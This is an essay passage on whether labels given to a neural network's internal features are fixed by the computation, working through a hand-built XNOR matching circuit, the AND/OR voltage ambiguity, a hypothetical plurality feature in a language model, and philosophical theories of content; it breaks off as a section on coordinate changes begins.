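# Whether a Neural Network's Internal Features Can Be Relabelled Without Changing the Computation

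## What a label on an internal feature claims

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes on the resulting list. Training sets the weights. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record or alter them, but they come with no explanation of what they mean. Interpretability research tries to supply one, usually by picking out part of the activations and naming it, as when a researcher decides that a certain neuron detects trees.

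A feature is the part researchers have picked out. It may be a single neuron, meaning one number in the list, or a direction. If a layer has four neurons, its activations form a point in four-dimensional space, and a weighted sum of the four numbers measures how far that point lies along a given direction. Researchers can treat this sum as a variable even though no single neuron holds it.

Changing a feature's label leaves every weight and activation the same, so running the network never reveals that a label is wrong. Someone has to work out how the feature should behave if the label is right, and then check whether it does.

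### A circuit with three gates

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit small enough to follow by hand. The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each either 0 or 1, and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they differ. The first gate computes B1 from A1 and A2, the second computes B2 from A3 and A4, and the third computes the circuit's output, C, from B1 and B2.

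| A1 and A2 | A3 and A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match (00 or 11) | match (00 or 11) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| match (00 or 11) | differ (01 or 10) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differ (01 or 10) | match (00 or 11) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| differ (01 or 10) | differ (01 or 10) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row covers four of the sixteen possible inputs, and the last three columns are also the truth table of an XNOR gate. Psychologists call the task hierarchical equality and have used it to test abstract thought in infants and animals. The task also works with more than two kinds of object. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) trains a network on such a version, where the correct answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and False for (A, B, C, C).

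A neural network can do the same job. In the one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, the first hidden layer has four neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

With inputs of 0 and 1, p = h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and q = h3 + h4 is the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer holds max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output neuron adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times the other two, and replaces any negative result with 0. If p equals q, the output is 0; otherwise it is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. So an output of 0 corresponds to C = 1, "the two relations agree", and any output above 0 corresponds to C = 0. For example, the input (1, 0, 1, 1) gives first-layer activations of (1, 0, 0, 0), so p = 1, q = 0 and the output is 0.01, which is correct because the first pair differs and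 the second matches.

In the first hidden layer, p is a direction, the sum of two neurons' activations, and in the next layer it is the activation of a single neuron. Trained networks are rarely this simple. Geiger and colleagues point out that training tends to produce overlapping encodings spread over many neurons, which is why many researchers look for directions.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has two meanings. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples from two influential papers, on vision networks and on how networks pack concepts together. In both, a feature is sometimes something inside the model, connected to others by weights or identical with a direction, and sometimes something in the picture, such as a dog's snout or the colour red. The essay separates these meanings with a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle, which is the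 internal state that does the representing, and the content, which is what that state is about. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content.

From here on, "feature" means a vehicle, and a label is a claim about the vehicle's content. In the hand-built network, the vehicle is the pair of neurons h3 and h4. If A3 and A4 stand for faces, the proposed content is something like "these two faces have the same expression". Finding the vehicle and determining its content are separate tasks, so a researcher can be right about which neurons matter but wrong about what they stand for.

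### Taking the names away

Programmers met the same problem before neural networks were common. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published a paper mocking bad habits in artificial intelligence, including the use of "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a column named after McDermott's paper, defines these as identifiers that describe what the programmer would like the code to do. In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott argues that researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" have assumed what they needed to prove. He advises them to call the loop "G0034" and see whether they can still persuade anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in later talk of programs that "read" medical texts, and in benchmarks named after the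 skill their makers hoped to measure.

The circuit passes McDermott's test fairly well. If B2 is renamed G0034, the truth table still shows a variable that is 1 when A3 and A4 match and 0 when they differ. But a reader can't tell from the table that the inputs were faces.

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses relabelling to challenge the belief that causal diagrams are easy to understand and neural networks are not. In a textbook diagram, the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth observes that the mathematics does not depend on those words. The same diagram could describe a person whose room temperature and exercise vary with the season, whose sleep depends on both, and whose productivity the next day depends on sleep. If every label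 were replaced with a random string, "the model would have the same content", but it would look about as opaque as a neural network. On this view, interpretability consists of connecting a model's internal symbols to things in the world, and a diagram with a node marked "tree" is not inherently more interpretable than a network with an unmarked neuron.

"Content" here means the mathematical content. In the philosophers' sense, content is the part that the random strings remove.

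The main reply under the post, in a later review, accepts the point about labels but objects that the title is too strong. Suppose a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters where a neural network needs 5,000. It would be reasonable to call the program more interpretable. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable and the comparison hardly matters. This seems right, and it leaves the argument about names intact. A small diagram is easier to interpret because a person can try out meanings for five nodes by hand, but the words printed on the nodes still prove nothing. Unlike a bare diagram, a working network usually has inputs and outputs with agreed meanings, such as pixels, words or answers. Geiger and colleagues take those meanings for granted and ask what the states in between can mean. That question is much more constrained than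 assigning meanings to a diagram whose inputs and outputs have no fixed meaning.

### The two sides of a label

A researcher who labels B2 "the last two inputs match" makes two claims. The first is that B2 should be 1 when those inputs are 00 or 11, and 0 when they are 01 or 10. The second is that the third gate should use B2 as the answer to whether the last two inputs match, so that changing B2 while leaving B1 alone reverses the output. The researcher can check the first claim by observation alone, but has to set B2 directly to check the second.

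Geiger and colleagues list three conditions under which a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two conditions correspond to the two sides of a label. An example of the third is forcing B2 to 0 when both faces are smiling (A3 = A4 = 1). The rest of the circuit then computes as if the faces differed, so the output is wrong if B1 is correct.

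The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because changing the label can remove an apparent error. A network might behave like the circuit except on one pair of inputs, which it treats as matching when they do not. One researcher says that the network represents sameness and gets that pair wrong. Another says that it represents "sameness, except for this pair", which fits the network better and leaves no error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that describing a network as misrepresenting something requires preferring some less accurate descriptions over more accurate ones, perhaps because they are simpler or predict more.

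The two sides of a label often fit together less neatly in language models than they do for B2 in the circuit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that becomes active mainly on text about business and financial competition. Judged by its inputs, it is a business feature, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words related to war. The two sides are related, since people write of trade wars and bidding wars, but a reader who knew only one would not guess the other.

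The same paper compares two descriptions for each of 100 features in Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. One description came from the inputs that activated the feature most, and the other from the vocabulary items that the feature's direction favours. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, the second was a broader version of the first, and for another 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues included only descriptions that had passed their tests on both inputs and outputs, so careless description alone does not explain the mismatches.

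Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score a feature's input and output roles separately. They study features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating words that also appear among the words its direction points to. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those same words. Few features score high on both. In Gemma 2, a layer 8 feature that responds to "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005, while a layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

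The "primary" feature affects the model's output despite its tiny output score. When Arad and colleagues amplified it hard enough, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "primary" does not describe this effect on the next word.

Both claims also apply to cases nobody has tested. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child has a state that represents sameness, the child should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows pointing up or down, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child failed, the state would represent, at best, sameness within some narrower range.

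### What a rival reading can change

Two researchers can agree on every number in the circuit and still describe it differently, and they may disagree only about the word. "Match", "same" and "equal" imply the same predictions about B2, while G0034 implies none until someone defines it.

They may disagree over what the values mean. Let 0 stand for a circle and 1 for a square at every input. A researcher who takes B2 = 1 to mean "the shapes differ" is then wrong, because B2 is 1 for two circles. But suppose the researcher also exchanges the meanings of 0 and 1 at A4. The input 00 is now a circle and a square, which do differ, and the reading of B2 is correct again. A swap in one place has to be paid for in another. (Swapping 0 and 1 on every wire turns each XNOR gate into its dual, XOR, with no change to the hardware.)

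A deeper disagreement concerns the variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit with D1 and D2 in place of B1 and B2. D1 is the same as B1 and records whether the first pair matches. D2 is computed from all four inputs at once and holds the final answer, which C copies. Switching between the two descriptions loses no information, since B2 can be recovered by checking whether D1 and D2 match.

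Finally, two labels may imply different algorithms. On inputs of 0 and 1, the circuit gives C = 1 whenever the number of 1s is even. A program that counted the 1s would produce the same outputs, and so would a circuit that compared A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 before comparing the results. But this second circuit has different intermediate values. The original gives B1 = B2 = 1 on both 0000 and 0011, while the second gives two 1s on 0000 and two 0s on 0011. Its intermediate values therefore can't be computed from B1 and B2 alone.

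### Three grades of the same computation

Whether a relabelling is harmless depends on what has to stay the same, and "the same computation" can mean at least three things.

The weakest grade requires the same outputs on all inputs. If the inputs are binary, the original circuit, the version with D1 and D2, the cross-paired circuit and the counting program are all the same computation by this standard, and choosing among them is a matter of taste. With more than two kinds of object, the cross-paired circuit is no longer equivalent to the original. For example, (A, B, C, C) should give False, but the cross-paired circuit compares A with C and B with C, and because both pairs differ, it outputs True.

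A stricter grade also requires the internal values at each corresponding stage to match, up to an invertible re-description (a rule that converts one set of values into the other and back without loss). Exchanging 0 and 1 on an internal variable meets this requirement, as does switching from B1 and B2 to D1 and D2, but cross-pairing does not.

Two networks can agree in their outputs without agreeing in this second way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse two-layer linear networks, which can be solved mathematically, and simulate non-linear ones. They find that networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, and different functions with similar ones. An invertible change of coordinates accounts for some of this freedom, but not all of it, because a hidden layer can also carry information that the later weights discard. They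 also find that tolerance to noise in the weights forces the representations to be specific to the task, while tolerance to noise in the inputs does not determine them.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This only appears to contradict half of the above, because "function" means something different in the two results. The proof concerns tasks that depend on the input, and what the representations preserve about those tasks. If two representations both preserve the whole input, they agree for every such task. Braun and colleagues study the networks' outputs. Two networks with identical hidden layers can still apply different final weights, so a comparison of hidden layers must also include the output to show that the networks behave alike.

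Under the remaining grade, intervening on a variable in one description and making the corresponding change in the other should produce corresponding results. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple algorithm describes a complicated system. The algorithm need not preserve every internal value of the system. In the hand-built network, h1 and h2 distinguish the input pair 10 from 01 and B1 does not, yet the network and the circuit respond alike to matched interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares such cases to assembly code, which describes what computer hardware does without detailing individual bits.

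At this grade, the verdict on D1 and D2 depends on which interventions a researcher allows. Setting B1 to 0 in the original circuit can change the output, but setting D1 to 0 never does, because C copies D2 and no other variable depends on D1. The label "first pair matches" then correctly describes D1's inputs, but D1 has no effect on the output for the label to describe. If the researcher may also replace the rule that computes a variable, the two circuits correspond perfectly. For example, holding D1 at 1 and making D2 compare only A3 with A4 has the same effect as setting B1 to 1. *Causal Abstraction* accordingly treats models related by a one-to-one map as equivalent descriptions of a single causal set-up. Geiger and colleagues accept that such a map gives full control over the system, but they doubt that it always gives a good explanation, because a description built from operations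 foreign to the way a system works is a poor guide to its behaviour on untested inputs.

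## Swapping what the values mean, and what could fix them

The simplest relabelling swaps the meanings of a variable's two values. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) illustrate the effects with a logic gate that has two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts). They note that the engineer Ralph Slutz had a similar example in about 1950.

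| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

Suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high voltage means true, the gate computes AND. If low voltage means true, the same gate computes OR, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

Fresco and colleagues use "grounding function" for the list of the gate's physical inputs and the physical outputs they produce. A labelling replaces the voltages with symbols such as 0 and 1, always using the same symbol for the same voltage. Labelling high voltage as 1 gives AND, which turns the input (0, 1) into 0, while labelling low voltage as 1 gives OR, which turns (0, 1) into 1. Neither labelling is more correct than the other, and they conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes. The grounding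 function can't be chosen in this way, because it is a hypothesis about the hardware that a voltmeter can refute. Their claim is therefore much weaker than Putnam and Searle's claim that practically any physical object computes practically anything.

AND and OR are duals, meaning that exchanging 0 and 1 throughout the truth table of one produces the other. The dual of a function f is 1 − f(1 − x1, …, 1 − xn). Some functions are self-dual, meaning they are their own duals, so the ambiguity doesn't affect them. Examples are the majority vote of three inputs and negation, since "0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0" means the same thing after the exchange. A circuit built only from self-dual parts is self-dual, but a self-dual circuit can also contain parts that are not. For example, two XOR gates in a row can compute whether an odd number of three inputs are 1, which is a self-dual function even though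 neither gate is self-dual.

Self-dual functions are rare. Of the 2^(2^n) functions of n binary inputs, 2^(2^(n−1)) are self-dual, which is a quarter of them for two inputs, a sixteenth for three and one in 65,536 for five. Fresco and colleagues use this count to answer the objection that only tiny circuits are ambiguous. But the count weights every possible function equally, and neither evolution nor training picks functions at random, so it mostly shifts the burden of proof to those who raise the objection.

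Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, goes further and lets each wire have its own convention. A device with the same behaviour as the voltage gate can then be labelled in eight ways, each giving a different function. For an XNOR gate, the eight labellings give only two functions, because flipping the labels on an even number of its three wires leaves it an XNOR gate and flipping an odd number makes it XOR.

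### Flipping the intermediate variables

This even-or-odd rule covers every value swap in the three-gate matching circuit. In the table below, the inputs A1 to A4 and the output C keep their usual values, and only B1 and B2 change.

| Flipped | Gate computing B1 | Gate computing B2 | Final gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | XNOR | XNOR | XNOR |
| B1 | XOR | XNOR | XOR |
| B2 | XNOR | XOR | XOR |
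| both | XOR | XOR | XNOR |

When both variables flip, the final gate stays the same, because two variables that mean "differ" are equal exactly when two variables that mean "match" are equal. Someone who could see only the final gate therefore couldn't tell which meaning the variables have. When only one variable flips, the final gate becomes XOR.

Once the inputs and outputs have fixed meanings, these are differences of notation. Suppose A1 is a circle and A2 a square, so that the B1 wire is low. One researcher writes B1 = 0 and reads it as "no match". Another has flipped the variable, so she writes B1 = 1 and reads it as "differ". Both take the low state to mean that the shapes don't match, and both predict that forcing the wire high will reverse the output. A circuit with k binary internal variables has 2^k notations of this kind. A researcher who flips the numbers but still reads 1 as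 "match" has made a mistake, which a single trial with two circles would reveal.

The hand-built network already uses the flipped notation, both for its intermediate variables p and q, which are 1 when a pair differs, and for its output. If every non-zero value counts as 1, the last step computes XOR, and it becomes the circuit's XNOR only after a change of notation. (For a direction, the matching move is to reverse its sign.)

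Fixing the inputs and outputs does less to settle how to sort physical states into values. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call this functional indeterminacy and distinguish it from the interpretative kind, which includes the AND/OR swap. Their example is a gate with three voltage ranges that emits 7–10 volts if exactly one input is in that range, 0–3 volts if both inputs are in the 0–3 range, and 4–6 volts in every other case. The gate computes XOR if the lower two ranges count as false, and OR if only the lowest does. XOR and OR are not duals, so swapping true and false does not turn one into the other.

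Activations vary continuously, so anyone who treats a feature as binary has to choose a cutoff. In the hand-built network, the output is either 0 or 0.01. With a cutoff just above 0, the network performs the matching task, but if the output is rounded to the nearest whole number, the network always answers 0.

### One feature with three labels

A language model's inputs and outputs are words, so we can usually rule out a simple swap of what a feature's values mean by checking it against those words. Labels that agree on nearly all ordinary text are harder to choose between. Suppose a model has a feature that is high on the subject "the keys" and low on the subject "the key", and that amplifying it makes "are" more likely as the next word. Three researchers label it "plural subject", "noun ending in s" and "makes the next verb *are*". A few subjects fit some of these labels but not others.

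| Subject | Plural? | Noun ending in s? | Is "are" correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the keys | yes | yes | yes |
| the key | no | no | no |
| the children | yes | no | yes |
| the lens | no | yes | no |
| you (one person) | no | no | yes |

Testing the feature on such cases doesn't always settle which label is right. If the feature is high on "the lens", a researcher can call that an error or choose a label that makes it correct, as with "sameness, except for this pair" in the matching task. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the general difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever causes it, this feature represents "plural or lens" and can never be wrong.

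In philosophy, a theory of content explains what makes a state stand for one thing and not another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend that interpretability researchers use these theories to improve how they assign content. The theories lead to different conclusions about the three labels, and some lead to none.

### Physical values and tasks

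Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, accepts that nothing in a gate makes it AND rather than OR, but argues that it still performs a definite computation. One gate might output 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts, while another does so when at least one input is. Either could serve as an AND gate, depending on which voltage the system treats as true. But given inputs of 0 and 5 volts, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 5, so we can tell them apart without interpreting the voltages. For Dewhurst, this physical difference is enough to identify a computation, and "AND" and "OR" are interpretations added later.

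This view is attractive because it is objective. In a neural network, the corresponding facts are the recorded activations, which no one disputes. But the view also implies that very few systems compute the same thing. Fresco and colleagues object that an AND gate that runs on 0–10 volts and one that runs on 50–100 volts would perform different computations, as would an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one. Dewhurst admits that the argument, taken to its extreme, may imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent, and suggests either letting the relevant experts decide which properties matter or accepting the result. Researchers who look for the same feature in two separately trained models could hardly accept that result. For the keys feature, the physical values identify the vehicle but don't rule out any of the three labels. This is consistent with Dewhurst's view,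 since Dewhurst expects content to depend on further factors, some of them perhaps outside the system.

Shagrir (2001), in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, instead uses the task to settle what the values mean. The central example, as Dewhurst reports it, is a pair of gates that distinguish three voltage ranges. If the low and middle ranges both count as 0, one gate computes AND and the other XOR, and together they add two binary digits, with 1 + 1 giving 10. If the middle and high ranges both count as 1, each gate computes OR. Both descriptions fit the same hardware, but it makes sense to call the device an adder if someone is using it to add. Shagrir concludes that what the states represent partly determines which computation the process is. Shagrir's later paper *In defense of the semantic view of computation* calls this reasoning the "master argument" for the semantic view.

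The example is persuasive for a device with an owner and a purpose, but the view needs an independent account of what the states represent. Fresco and colleagues point out that the nature of representation is itself a difficult and disputed problem. Dewhurst, following the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, also worries about circularity, because a theorist who wants computational structure to help explain content can't also use content to settle the structure. In the language model, if the task is to make verbs agree with their subjects, "plural subject" is the natural label for the keys feature. If the task is to predict the next word in a body of text, which describes the training more literally, a feature that detects a final s might do nearly as well. The choice of label therefore depends on how we describe the task.

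### The parts on either side

Fresco and colleagues prefer to look at what comes just before and just after the ambiguous part. Their case study is the lobula giant movement detector, a neuron in the locust's visual system that helps the insect escape from objects on a collision course. One of its inputs depends on how fast the object's image is growing and the other on how large the image is. The two signals meet in a region that sums them. Whether that region "adds" depends on what the signals stand for, because adding the logarithms of two numbers amounts to multiplying the numbers, as on a slide rule.

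The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues tested whether the neuron as a whole adds or multiplies size and speed. Additive combinations did not fit its firing rates. The team also found parts of the neuron that could make it multiply. The branches that receive the speed signal compress it roughly logarithmically, and the site where the neuron generates spikes exponentiates the sum of the two signals. Since exp(log a + log b) = ab, the steps before and after the addition turn a sum into a product. The match is approximate because the size signal goes through an S-shaped transformation rather than a logarithmic one.

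This is a good model for work on networks because it turns a question about meaning into a search for particular mechanisms. Fresco and colleagues think that stopping at "the region either adds or multiplies" gives up too early, since more research showed which of the two the neuron uses. They say that the summing region offers two functions and the neighbouring parts "tap off" one of them, while other parts might tap off addition in a different visual task. They do not claim that the region itself multiplies. Piccinini, by contrast, holds that a system's immediate context determines which computation it performs.

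The same could happen with the keys feature. One later component might use it as "plural subject" to choose a verb, while another uses it as "noun ending in s" to answer a question about a word's last letter. It would then be a mistake to look for a single correct label.

Fresco and colleagues acknowledge a possible regress here. If the neighbouring parts also compute, their functions may be just as ambiguous, and the result holds only relative to some reading of them. The regress stops where the neighbours are not computational or where the wider system is self-dual. In language models it usually stops sooner, because tracing the connections far enough leads to words.

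### Information, use and error

A label should at least describe something that affects the network's behaviour. Requiring a causal role ensures this and rules out features that merely correlate with the output, but it does little to determine which label is right. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that researchers now call practically any causal step between a network's input and output a representation, which turns the representational theory of mind into an "utterly vacuous outlook". *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) considers a stricter rule, under which a state represents a condition if the condition causes the state and the state then produces a response to the condition, but finds that this is still not enough. Judged by causal role alone, "makes the next verb *are*" seems the best of the three labels,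 but only because it describes an effect and makes no claim about the subject.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations on some input to misrepresent the property.

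Harding's conditions resemble the three that Geiger and colleagues give, but Harding's are specific to a particular task and take the form of tests that researchers can run.

The information criterion is easy to meet. Yetman defines the information Y carries about X as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), the drop in uncertainty about X once Y is known. Suppose half the subjects in a text are plural, and 96 per cent of the plurals and 4 per cent of the singulars end in s. A feature that tracks only the final s then carries about 0.76 bits of information about number, out of a possible 1, so the criterion accepts both "final s" and "number" as labels for it.

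Testing how a network uses a feature narrows down the possible labels only if the test can separate properties that usually occur together. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that iterative null space projection, a popular method, can't do this. The method removes every direction in the activations that a linear classifier can use to predict a given property, and researchers then check whether the model performs worse. For the keys feature, removing what predicts "plural" would also remove most of what predicts "ends in s", so worse performance would support either label.

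In Yetman's own version, a state represents a feature of the world or of the input if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The behaviour must extend beyond one task, as a map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other, not just along one route. For the keys feature, this suggests looking beyond the next verb. If amplifying the feature also makes the model more likely to write "they" later on, the label "makes the next verb *are*" is too narrow, and "noun ending in s" gives no reason to expect the effect. This seems the most useful test for separating the labels, since it needs no rare nouns.

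Harding includes the misrepresentation criterion because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman drops it and replies that success and failure also depend on how a system uses its representations. Someone who consistently holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that is accurate only for the highways.

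These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't predict success, but not that a state could represent something without being able to get it wrong. The highways example even depends on a map that misrepresents the other streets. Yetman is looking for conditions that are enough for representation, and may not need the criterion for that. It is harder to do without when choosing between labels, because labels differ in what they count as an error. If the keys feature stays low on "the children" and the model then writes "is", the feature is wrong under the label "plural subject". Under "noun ending in s", the feature is right and the model is relying on a crude rule. The label "makes the next verb *are*" treats the feature as an instruction, so the feature can fail to have its effect but can't misdescribe the subject.

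Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, treats the possibility of error as a core mark of the kind of representation that theories of cognition try to explain. Wu adds that the error must count as an error within the system's own organisation, not just to an outside observer. Interpretability research seldom checks for this, and according to the forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, most of the field does not handle misrepresentation at all.

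### What training rewarded

Many philosophers explain error through function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. A state can likewise have the function of indicating something and sometimes indicate it wrongly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports wide agreement among philosophers of cognitive science that a causal or informational link is not enough for content, which also requires functions supplied by selection or learning. For a neural network, training would take the place of natural selection.

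The feature's training history gives the label "plural subject" its best support so far. Training strengthened the connections that led to correct predictions, including predictions of "are" after "children" and of "is" after "lens". If the feature survived because it helped with these predictions, its function is to track grammatical number, and a low value on "the children" is a malfunction.

But theories of this kind disagree about which meaning a feature has. A toad snaps at small moving things, most of which are food. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the toad's visual state represents the visible properties it has the function of responding to. Others hold that it represents food, because that is what the toad needs for its snapping to succeed. If the keys feature works by responding to a final s, Neander's approach supports the label "noun ending in s", while the rival approach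 supports "plural subject".

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Fodor's objection that selection can't settle such disputes. If all the small moving things in an environment are food, a mechanism for catching small moving things is also a mechanism for catching food, and selection favours it equally under either description. English partly avoids this problem because "children" and "lens" are common enough for training to reward the two rules differently. But training can't distinguish between properties that always occur together in the training text.

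*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises a further problem. A function that gives a state content about the world has to connect the state with some external condition, and it is hard to find such a function in training that only rewards predicting text. The paper discusses an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who suggest that later training to align a model's answers with the facts could provide one. The problem matters little for the keys feature, because the number of a grammatical subject is a property of the text. It would matter more if someone labelled the feature "there are several keys on the table".

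Theories based on history also have trouble with systems that have no history. Philosophers discuss Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person, created by chance and with no evolutionary past. The hand-built network is a less extreme case, since Geiger and colleagues chose its weights and never trained it. On these theories, either their intentions give its neurons a function or the neurons have none, even though training might have produced the same weights. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports the philosopher Nicholas Shea's answer that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but acquire it as Swampman interacts with the world, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This answer helps less with a network whose weights no longer change.

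### Relations among the states

A dot on a map stands for Toronto partly because of its position relative to the other dots. Theories of structural correspondence extend this idea to internal states. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the layout of the surroundings. In some models of route planning, the animal's brain runs through this pattern offline to find the shortest way to a goal.

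The mathematician Max Newman published the standard objection in 1928. If we pair any five objects with five towns and call two objects "linked" whenever their towns are neighbours, the links match the map exactly, whichever towns are neighbours. So knowing that some relation among the objects matches the map tells us only that there are enough objects.

The usual reply is that the system must use the relation. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) proposes four criteria to filter out trivial matches, one of which is that later processes must use the structure to produce behaviour. Place cells meet this criterion if the planning models are right, but the invented links between five arbitrary objects don't, because no later process uses them. The reply works, but it makes structure depend on use, which raises the problem of how to tell one use from another.

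A single binary feature has almost no structure that could fix what its values mean. "Plural" and "singular" are two different values, but so are "ends in s" and "does not end in s", and swapping the values in either pair leaves the structure unchanged. A larger set of features could help fix the meanings if "plural" had a distinctive place among the features for verbs, pronouns and words such as "these".

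Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tests how much the relations alone reveal. The networks classify handwritten digits and have ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig shuffles these neurons and tries to identify them without running the network on any image. The method measures how similar the incoming weights are for each pair of neurons and records the results in a ten-by-ten table. It then tries all 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons and picks the one that best fits a reference table, averaged from five networks whose neurons have known labels.

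The method identified every neuron correctly across ten networks trained with dropout, which switches off some neurons at random during training. It identified 38 per cent in networks with standard training, though this varied widely between networks, and 10 per cent in untrained networks, as expected by chance. The two kinds of trained network classified digits about equally well, so good performance doesn't guarantee a distinctive structure. In a separate test on dropout networks, a learned decoder identified which digit each neuron stood for with 74 per cent accuracy when it saw all ten neurons. When it saw only two, it was right half the time, which is chance. Two neurons have only one similarity between them, and it is the same whichever neuron comes first. This is another case of the value swap, and measuring the similarity more precisely wouldn't show which neuron is which.

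With more than two states, the relations inside a network can remove a great deal of ambiguity, but the meanings still come from outside the network. The reference networks have labelled outputs, and if someone had swapped the names "three" and "seven" in all of them, the method would have reproduced the swap and fitted just as well. The method establishes that a neuron plays the same part as the "seven" neuron in other networks. Lässig acknowledges that the results assume a context, including the kind of data and what the decoder is meant to find, and argues that this is a practical limit. A decoder identified from the output weights alone whether a dropout network had learned digits or items of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy, but it was trained on networks whose data someone had already labelled.

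### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan questions whether there is a further fact to find. In her view, a computational theory describes a process in formal, mathematical terms, and ordinary content is a gloss that theorists add to connect the process with the system's surroundings. Different purposes may call for different glosses. A linguist might label the keys feature "plural subject", while an engineer who wants to control the model's output might prefer "makes the next verb *are*". This fits how researchers often work, and it explains why they can still argue over labels after they agree on the data.

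Shagrir replies that the ambiguity of gates is a problem for Egan too. If a theorist needs content to decide whether a device computes AND or OR, and content is a gloss, then the computational description is partly a gloss as well. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan restates the argument with the example of a system that moves an arm when at least one of two sensors detects something. We would naturally call the component that does this an OR gate. But if the sensors gave a high voltage when they detected nothing, and the arm moved on a low voltage, the same component would move the arm only when both sensors detected something, and we would naturally call it an AND gate. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir asks whether Egan can still treat computation as a real feature of the system in such cases.

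The objection applies mainly to the mathematical description. It is weaker against the idea that researchers choose everyday labels to suit their purposes from among those that fit the evidence. The three labels for the keys feature lead to different predictions about "the children", "the lens" and "you", so researchers can test those predictions and choose by purpose only among the labels that pass.

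## Changing the coordinates of the same activations

The three labels for the keys feature were competing names for the same direction. Researchers can also disagree about which directions to label, because many coordinate systems describe the same activations equally well.

Changing coordinates can mean two things. A researcher can leave the network alone and apply any invertible conversion to the recorded activations, as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Alternatively, the researcher can rewrite the weights so that the network itself computes the converted activations, and adjust the later weights so that the outputs stay the same. Such a rewriting is a symmetry of the network, and whether one exists for a given conversion depends on the operations the network applies between the two sets of weights.

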